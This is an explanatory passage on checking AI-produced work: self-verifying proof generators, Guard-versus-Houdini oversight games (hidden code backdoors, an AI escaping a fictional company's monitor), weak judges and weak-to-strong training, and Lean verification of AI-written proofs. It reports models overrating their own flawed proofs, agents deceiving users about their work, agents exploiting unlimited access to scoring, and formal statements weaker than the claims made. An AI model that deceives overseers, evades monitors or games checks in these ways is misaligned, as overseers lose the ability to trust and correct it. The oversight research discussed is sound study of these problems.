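1. Mathematicians graded a sample of AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers trained a verifier to criticise proofs and predict these grades.
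2. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting a low grade and inventing faults to justify it. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded its criticisms, and the researchers used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the faults are real. They then added its verdict to the verifier's reward.
3. The researchers trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would grade highly.
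4. They also made the generator criticise and grade each of its own proofs, and rewarded it for doing so accurately.

The last stage was necessary because the generator at first tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward was

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of its own grade × quality of its criticism

If the generator writes a worthless proof, it earns 0.24 for rating the proof accurately and explaining why it fails, and nothing for rating it perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate rating brings the total to 0.62, while a perfect rating brings it to at most 0.50. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the maximum of 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair the faults before submitting the proof.

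As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. The researchers produced these examples by having the verifier criticise each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check each criticism. A proof received a low grade if the meta-verifier confirmed enough criticisms and full marks if it confirmed none. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its grades agreed well with those of experts.

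For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the errors in its proof.

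In these tests, one model did all the writing and checking. This is a counterexample to the claim that a useful check needs a separate agent, at least for competition mathematics. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a check needs some outside element, because outside information had entered earlier through the contest problems, a written marking scheme, and the mathematicians' grades for proofs and criticisms. In training, the generator also faced a verifier whose standards it could not change.

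The automatic grading added computation but no new human judgment. If a single reading by the verifier has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier never recognises that type of flaw, the proof will get full marks from all 64 readings, and the next verifier will be trained to accept such proofs. Only an outside check, such as the comparison with expert grades, can reveal flaws of that type. Shao and colleagues report that the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this improvement had no outside check. The scores came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier was trained to score well with.

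### Limits of self-checking and limits of particular models

GPT-4's failure to check colourings was a limit of that model. The prompt listed every link in the network, and the check only required comparing the colours at each end, so a language model could in principle do it reliably. The DeepSeekMath generator's tendency to approve its own flawed proofs was also a limit of a particular model, since further training largely removed it. The scores that fell in 2023 are therefore better evidence that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning, as the title of Huang and colleagues' paper says, than that they never can.

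When a model uses the same false belief to produce an answer and to check it, however, a more careful check will only confirm the mistake. Davidson and colleagues found that giving frontier models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve their overall ability to verify facts. With more time, GPT 5.4 accepted more statements, both correct and incorrect. A better model will have fewer false beliefs, but it will not find the remaining ones by checking its own answers.

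A second model has the same limit if it shares the belief. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about past stock-market prices correctly, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as expected by chance. A table of historical prices, which cannot reason, would have exposed those errors.

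## Oversight games between weaker and stronger models

When an overseer can't look up the facts, it may have only its own judgment for checking a more capable model's work. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) is the main attempt to measure how far behind the overseer can fall. It treats oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get away with it, and rates the players with the Elo system from chess.

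### Elo ratings

An Elo rating sums up how well a player does against others, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A Guard rated 100 points lower than the Houdini wins 36% of games, one rated 200 lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 lower wins 9%.

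Each model played both roles against the others and received a separate rating for each role, because a model that is good at spotting lies may be bad at telling them. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with a third rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level of ability, a model can't play at all, and slight improvements don't help. Above that level, skill rises linearly with ability until the model plays perfectly, after which more ability makes no difference.

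They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then move to a total between 17 and 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of these. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals. Language models wrote programs to play this game, and the programs' ratings broadly followed the three stages, levelling off once models found the perfect strategy.

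### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games:

- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges which answer is right.
- **Mafia.** Five Guards play villagers who must work out, by talking and voting, which player is secretly the Houdini.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard reads the program and decides whether it contains one.
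- **Wargames.** The Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. Another language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings and used the lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability.

| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
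|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays nearly level | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is smaller than it looks because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a Guard that acts at random in the other games almost never wins. If a judge is right 51.7% of the time whichever answer is true, correct answers pass only 1.07 times as often as wrong ones. At this capability gap, a pass is weak evidence in all four games.

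The predictions also go beyond the data. The 14 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1103, to ChatGPT-4o, rated 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart.

### Why the game matters so much

A gap in general ability hurts the Guard only to the extent that it makes the Houdini better at the game. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini have the same general ability and are evenly matched, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If each point adds one point of skill at the game, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If each adds a quarter of a point, it falls to 36%.

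The Guard's slope matters when developers can improve the overseer too. If skill rises twice as fast with general ability for Guards as for Houdinis, raising both models' general ability by the same amount helps the Guard, even though the gap in general ability stays the same. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks in which the Guard starts ahead and gains skill faster.

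The slopes also help explain the low scores. In Wargames the Houdini's line is nearly flat, so widening the gap makes little difference to a single check. The 9.4% score must be low mostly because the game favours the Houdini at any level of ability. It may depend more on which stories the narrator finds plausible than on capability gaps.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini's line rises because more capable models produced working faults more often. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. The line should therefore flatten once nearly every attempt works, and the prediction of 10.0% may be too pessimistic for the Guard. However, the hidden faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, so Guards may do worse outside the game.

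### Nested oversight

If the capability gap is too wide to oversee in one step, an overseer might use several smaller steps. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both Guards and Houdinis. The final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in skill at the game. A Houdini with only the first Guard's general ability would have 500 points less skill, which would put it 200 points behind the Guard. So the game favours Guards when abilities are equal. If the overseer divides the gap into n equal steps, the Houdini's lead in each step is

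500/n − 200

With one step, the Houdini is 300 points ahead, and the Guard's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.75), or 15.1%. With two steps, the lead is only 50 points, and each step succeeds 42.9% of the time. The chance that both succeed is 0.429 × 0.429, or 18.4%.

| Steps | Houdini's lead in each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
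| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

More steps can hurt because each one adds another chance to fail. The Guard's advantage never exceeds 200 points, however small the steps are, so no step can succeed more than 76% of the time. Beyond two steps, adding another improves each step's odds too little to offset the extra chance of failure.

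Nested oversight works much better when the game strongly favours the Guard. Suppose the Houdini still leads by 300 points in skill at the game, but by 1,500 points in general ability. A Houdini with the same general ability as the first Guard would then trail it by 1,200 points in the game. Oversight in one step still succeeds 15% of the time, but each of five smaller steps would succeed more than 99% of the time, and all five would succeed 97% of the time. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal general ability, or if the Houdini has the advantage, a single step is best.

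The success rates in the table of games already assume that each game uses the best number of steps and that the steps are independent. Real steps may affect one another, and Engels and colleagues note that this could make errors either compound or cancel out.

They hope that more realistic games could help estimate the chance that powerful AI escapes human control, in a way comparable to the safety standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors. But prompts told every Houdini to work against the Guard, so a failure rate measured this way applies to an AI that is trying to evade oversight. An estimate of the overall risk would also need the chance that an AI tries to.

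### Old models and chat ratings

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and current models are far more capable than any they tested. The linear trends they found may not hold for these newer models. In the counting game, the trend flattened once models had solved it.

Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one. Ratings from different pools of players don't share a scale. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess programs written by AI agents, warns that a rating of 1800 earned against one group of opponents differs from 1800 earned against another. A gap of 400 points between two chatbots means voters would prefer the higher-rated one about ten times in 11, but it doesn't measure how much better that chatbot is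 at hiding or finding a fault.

General ability may be the wrong thing to measure. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Every critic was better at judging solutions than at solving problems, but that alone was not enough. The models solved 60–74% of problems and judged 76–91% of solutions correctly.

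### A weak judge with a logic solver

The Guards in these games had to rely on reading and reasoning, whereas *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also gave weak judges a tool. It tested whether judges could tell when an agent had deceived its user about its work, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters in both roles. Judges working alone were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62–71% about the largest.

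In the alternative method, the judge breaks the user's request into small factual questions and answers them from the record of what the agent did. A logic solver then works out whether the facts satisfy the request. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 96% for agents of every size, and even the 7-billion-parameter judge was right about the largest agents more than 90% of the time. The solver and the record of the agent's actions are the outside elements in this method. The solver combines the facts the same way regardless of how persuasive the agent is.

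The judge must still get the facts and the rules right. Zhou and colleagues explain the method with an example in which a user wants a hotel stay that starts on the day a flight arrives. The formal rule requires only that the stay start no earlier than that day, so a booking that started a week late would pass.

The method also did less well on everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, where it was right 64–82% of the time, even with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three frontier models, so any error they shared would count as correct.

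### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Overseers sometimes need to know a model's overall accuracy more than whether a particular answer is right. Having people grade thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

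A weaker judge's marks can be badly misleading on their own. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong about the other 20. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks the additional correct answers wrong and the models' errors right, so it gives A 95% and B 85%, when the true scores are 85% and 95%.

The usual remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the answers, measure the judge's average error on that sample, and use it to correct the overall score the judge gives the model. Suppose the model's answers and the judge's marks are each right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all the wrong answers, and its only mistakes are to reject some right ones. It then passes 80 out of every 100 answers when it should pass 90, so the model's score has to be raised by 10 percentage points.

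But people have to estimate that correction from their sample. If the judge and the model are each wrong on one answer in ten, measuring the judge's error rate takes as many human labels as measuring the model's. With 1,000 human labels, the corrected score is therefore no more precise than the score from those labels alone, even if the judge has marked millions of answers.

The judge is still of some use, because the two estimates have largely unrelated errors. Averaging them gives the precision of 1,800 human labels. In general, a judge can multiply the value of human labels by at most

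1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. In this example ρ² is 0.44, which gives the factor of 1.8. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit if it uses random samples and knows nothing else about the judge. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The factor is then at most 2.

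In tests on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, savings from simple pass-or-fail marks never reached a factor of 2, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. A judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model can save more, up to a factor of 10 if it makes a fifth as many.

The theorem concerns the resources needed to measure a model's average performance on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as giving one, so it doesn't rule out useful checks by weak verifiers. The limit doesn't apply to a Sudoku checker, for example, because it always marks solutions correctly, even though it can't solve a puzzle. Reliable information from another source about the judge's errors could also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the rates at which a judge passes right and wrong answers in its estimate.

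### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

A weak supervisor might also train a strong model without being able to check all its work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model trained on a weak model's flawed labels would copy the flaws or do better than its supervisor. They measured the result by the *performance gap recovered*:

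(trained strong model − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels but 90% when trained on correct labels, then training on the supervisor's labels recovers half of the 30-point gap.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks with labels from a GPT-2-level model, and encouraged it to be confident when it disagreed with a label. According to OpenAI's summary, *weak to strong generalization*, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The strong model already had much of the ability it needed, so the labels could convey the task without showing how to handle every case. Training on the labels without encouraging confidence still left it far short of its full ability.

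Later work suggests that a strong student can be trained on too many of a weak teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that, in large experiments with language models, adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. With enough examples, the student probably learns the teacher's mistakes as well. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), smaller teachers improved an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy on later tasks but made it worse at predicting text like its training data.

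Researchers have tried to pass on only the useful part of a weak teacher's supervision. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates, before training begins, which of the teacher's labels to trust. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the student on the difference between a model that is good at a task and one that is worse at it, because imitating the teacher directly would pull the student down towards the teacher's level.

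The largest recent gain came from AI agents. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% within five days and cost about $18,000.

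The agents could submit their predictions for scoring against the correct labels as often as they liked, and some found ways to exploit this. The winning method trained the strong model without correct labels, but the agents had used scores based on those labels to choose it. An overseer of a model more capable than any human would have no such scores. The method carried over to new math and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

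Calculating the performance gap recovered also requires correct labels. Where nobody can supply them, developers can't measure whether a strong model has learned the task or its supervisor's mistakes.

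## Theorems proved by AI and checked by computer

In mathematics, a small program can confirm that a proof is valid even if nobody has read it. Such a program is the core of a *proof assistant*, software in which people or AI models write statements and proofs in an exact language. AI companies mostly use one called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose that if it rains, the match is off, and that if the match is off, the pub is full. It is raining, so the pub is full. In Lean, this theorem and its proof look like this:

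```
theorem pub_is_full (Rain Off Full : Prop)
    (h1 : Rain → Off) (h2 : Off → Full) (h3 : Rain) : Full :=
  h2 (h1 h3)
```

The first two lines are the *statement*. They name the three assumptions h1, h2 and h3, and after the last colon they give the conclusion, Full. The third line is the *proof object*, which records every step of the argument. Lean treats a proof of "if P, then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A program called the *kernel* then checks the third line:

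1. h1 needs a proof of Rain. h3 is one, so "h1 h3" is a proof of Off.
2. h2 needs a proof of Off. "h1 h3" is one, so "h2 (h1 h3)" is a proof of Full.
3. The statement asks for a proof of Full, so the kernel accepts.

If the third line were "h2 h3", the kernel would reject it, because h2 needs a proof of Off and h3 is a proof of Rain. The kernel only compares expressions, so it would do the same if the three words stood for claims about prime numbers.

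Research proofs repeat steps like these millions of times, with a few more rules for defining objects and reasoning about all whole numbers. People write short commands called *tactics*, which Lean expands into the full proof object, rather than writing the object by hand. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tactics can be untrusted programs, because a proof is accepted only if the kernel's check of what they produce succeeds. An AI model that writes the tactics can be untrusted for the same reason.

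The kernel has only several thousand lines of code. It is a working example of the small trusted checker that can stop the regress of verifiers, and the clearest case of a verifier far less capable than the generator. The rules of logic come from outside the generator, and so does the theorem's statement if someone else wrote it.

The check can still take a lot of computing. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked a mathematician to look at it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician recalls running out of memory before succeeding on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. AI-written Lean files can also run other programs while Lean processes them, so the mathematician first isolated the code from the rest of the computer.

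The kernel can have mistakes too. Lean's developers reported a soundness bug in August 2026. Independently written kernels offer some protection against such bugs, but none can show whether Lean's rules are consistent.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP in one evening

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses a table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). There are six ways to choose one number from each row without using a column twice, and each choice gives a product. The *determinant* adds three of the products and subtracts the other three, which gives 0. The *permanent* adds all six, which gives 450.

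The number of products grows very quickly with the size of the table. The determinant has shortcuts that need only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, but the theorem implies that the permanent has no such shortcuts for ordinary numbers.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's release contained a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. An internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean version, and researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with 440,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026).

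Lean had checked every step of Anthropic's formal proof by the time of its release, and anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the check. No mathematician had checked it by then, as the release stated, and none had by November 25, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). People still had to check whether the formal theorem is the one Valiant conjectured.

OpenAI had worked similarly fast in October on the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. The company released both on October 26 with two other major results. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned each of the three results a team of outside experts to verify it,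 explain it and check whose earlier work it used.

This change was rapid. In June, Lance Fortnow advised readers of the blog Computational Complexity not to try to settle P versus NP in Lean, because the field's definitions are so messy to formalise. He couldn't get an AI to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. By September, the blog reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. In a November post titled *VP ≠ VNP*, Fortnow called the new theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

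### Statements that are false and statements that are too weak

Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that once a proof compiles, people only have to check that the main statement and the definitions it uses mean what they should. A mistake in either can have two quite different effects.

Xena gives an example of the first. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version states this for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean will accept it as a meaningful statement, but the kernel will reject any attempted proof.

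VP ≠ VNP contains a similar trap. Anthropic's paper covers every *field*, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant, which does have a shortcut. The formal statement "the permanent has no shortcut in any field" would therefore be false, and no one could prove it. For those fields, mathematicians have to use a different polynomial, as 凤凰网 notes.

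The kernel gives no such protection against a statement that is true but weaker than intended. By definition, polynomials in VP and VNP may not have too high a degree. If someone left that condition out of the definition of VP, "VP ≠ VNP" would have a very short proof. Repeated squaring computes x to the power 2ⁿ in n multiplications, so this polynomial would be in VP, but its degree is far too high for VNP. The kernel would accept that proof. The main theorem in Anthropic's paper avoids this particular problem because it puts a minimum on the size of the calculation.

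A successful proof is therefore also evidence that the formal statement says what was intended, but only against mistakes that would make the statement false. The classification of finite simple groups shows how heavily people can rely on this evidence. These groups are the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the original proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents formalised the proof in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter to the statement. When Xena's post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and thought the best evidence for the formal statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

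If one of those definitions described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, making the claim that the list is complete false. But if a definition let in extra groups, the claim would still be true, so a person would have to notice the mistake, unless the formal theorem also includes the claim that everything on the list belongs there.

Sometimes the theorem checked by computer is not the paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, around 38 of the 290 theorems with code have Lean files that do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked. In December, the company posted six papers claiming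 that infinitely many "exotic" four-dimensional spheres exist, but the theorem checked in Lean concerns a single example, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

An author can also add *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* claims to be a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP and adds two axioms, which it says are classical results with published proofs. Arthanari (2026), *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, claims the opposite. If the kernel accepts both, at least one has a statement, definition or axiom that doesn't mean what its author thinks, unless Lean is inconsistent. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so the added ones are easy to find, but deciding whether they are true still takes ordinary mathematical work.

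### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

The results that OpenAI announced on October 26 included a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This settles half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. Five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to examine the proof. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so the committee was unusually well placed to judge the specification.

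On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking the Lean definitions and problem statements against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof against the written one.

They had finished by November 25, a month after the announcement. Douglas and colleagues write that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal statement that OpenAI had offered as the test of its result was slightly too weak, because a theory could satisfy it without being Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

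The kernel cannot detect this kind of mistake, which was found by people who had not written the proof. They needed to know what Yang–Mills theory is, but they didn't need to be able to produce the proof themselves. The kernel removes the need for a capable verifier of the steps, but an expert still has to check the specification.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean could not have helped with this because it does not record where ideas come from. When the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, it marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

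Whether the theorem matters is a separate question. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post that Planet Musings (2026) republished, called the existence of the theory important but expected it to have little effect on most experts' research, since experiments had already convinced them of it. Strassler would have been far more impressed by a proof of the other half of the Millennium problem, which concerns why the particles that carry the strong force never appear on their own.

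An earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, led to a similar dispute. The official problem has more than one version, and the company's September 2026 proof covers one with an added force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) reports that mathematicians expected that version to be much easier and found it less interesting. They also disputed the credit and whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and none of these objections concerned a faulty step.

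### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose, and so do many AI systems. Checking such proofs requires understanding them, as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier did in competition mathematics. Research problems are a harder test because they have no marking scheme.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes proofs in prose, checks them and revises them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Tony Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes running it on 700 questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's own checks narrowed its answers to about 200 that looked promising, and mathematicians then graded them.

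| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Passing Aletheia's checks was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right. In the 50 cases in the middle row, the model had interpreted the question in a way that often made it trivial. Writing each answer in Lean would have exposed the 137 wrong proofs, but if the model had also written the formal statements, the kernel would have accepted these 50. Only 13 of the 63 accepted answers, about a fifth, would have addressed the intended question. A person can prevent this by writing the formal statement before the model starts, provided they interpret Erdős correctly.

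Most of the 13 also turned out to have solutions in the literature already. Shurui Liu counts four open problems that Aletheia solved on its own.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results from a prose checker. They collected 18 unsolved research problems from experts, and their system solved five of them without help. In one configuration it produced 214 candidate proofs. The verifier passed 17, and the experts accepted all 17.

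Even with no errors in 17 proofs, the true share of wrong proofs among those that pass could be as high as about 16%. The evidence is also less varied than 17 separate results would be, because the system solved only five problems and several of the proofs were probably of the same result. The experts' verdicts don't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

The same model, GPT-5.5, wrote and checked these proofs, so there was no capability gap. In An and colleagues' earlier attempts, one model also did both jobs, in separate sessions, and often passed its own subtle mistakes. The final design gives the verifier only the original problem and the finished proof, without the reasoning that led to it. The verifier first compares the proof's problem statement word by word with the original, since models sometimes changed an assumption or proved only a special case. It then checks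 that each cited theorem exists and establishes what the proof needs, and finally examines the argument step by step. The original problem and the published literature come from outside the model, and checking against them may explain much of the improvement.

A good procedure can also make up for a less capable model. Shurui Liu describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent flags possible errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found an error that three more recent frontier systems had missed in 12 rounds of reviewing a number theory paper. On the newer GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Liu lists. Liu works with the system's developers and selected these cases, so the cases show what such a checker can do but not how often it succeeds.

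The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October allow a rough comparison between prose and formal proof. Within days, according to Liu, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign.

Experts can reliably check proofs written in prose, but it takes them a lot of time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together 30 experts for two days in October to grade five AI systems' solutions to ten problems. The grading took more than one expert-day per solution, even though every problem was known to have a solution of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions.

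### Valid theorems and valuable ones

A checker that is always right about validity still can't tell which theorems are worth having. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an equation that combines the golden ratio, Euler's identity and two famous functions. A computer verified it at once, but the equation only amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

They also modeled the problem with a generator that produces an endless series of statements and can ask a perfect checker whether any statement is valid. The generator can learn which valid statements are also valuable only from a growing list of examples, the literature, which will never include all the valuable ones. They proved that the checker doesn't widen the range of cases in which a generator can learn to produce all the valuable statements missing from the literature and nothing else.

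Suppose two ideas of what is valuable both fit the literature so far, and both pick out only valid statements. The checker accepts every statement that either idea picks out, so its answers can't help the generator choose between the two ideas. As a test of value among valid statements, the checker has a ratio of 1, like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge.

A generator that uses the checker can cover every missing valuable statement without producing a false one, though it will also produce trivial ones. In some cases, no generator can do this without the checker.

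Li and colleagues also worked out how many trivial statements a generator must produce. Suppose the literature covers 40% of the valuable statements. In the hardest family of cases they study, a generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can be sure of reaching at most 20% of the valuable ones. If it never stops producing trivial statements, it can reach 80%, even if the trivial ones become very rare, with only about a thousand among the first million statements.

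These results describe an endless process in which an adversary chooses the examples. The model leaves out the possibility that a real generator could also learn about value by asking mathematicians what interests them. Their answers would be an outside element for judging value, as the kernel is for checking validity.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and they may not learn this from a Lean file. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, with a Lean version. In a post of October 30, Scott Aaronson wrote that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had spent essentially all of her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof, with help from colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and then gave talks explaining it. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes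 a less successful attempt, in which a specialist who had followed the calculations in another OpenAI proof still had "no idea" what they showed about the wider field.

The programme committee for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The video can show reviewers whether at least one author understands the proof, but not whether the proof is valid.

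## Judging alignment research done by AI

A program can check every step of an AI-written mathematical proof, but researchers usually have no such program for an AI-written argument that a new training method will keep future models honest. They may have little to go on except whether the argument is convincing. Many people still hope to hand much of the work of AI alignment to AI.

Some people hope AI can do alignment research because human researchers may not be able to do enough of it in time. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that alignment may need a lot of work done quickly, while human researchers are slow and few. His talk focuses on building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a goal inspired by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. This would be an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment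 research, which would then help align more capable systems.

Developers would use alignment research done by AI to judge whether the next model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resulting safety estimate could be catastrophically misleading even if no AI is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goal. On tasks that are hard to supervise, people with flawed judgment would miss an AI's unintentional mistakes, and the overall estimate would include them.

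### Is evaluation easier than generation?

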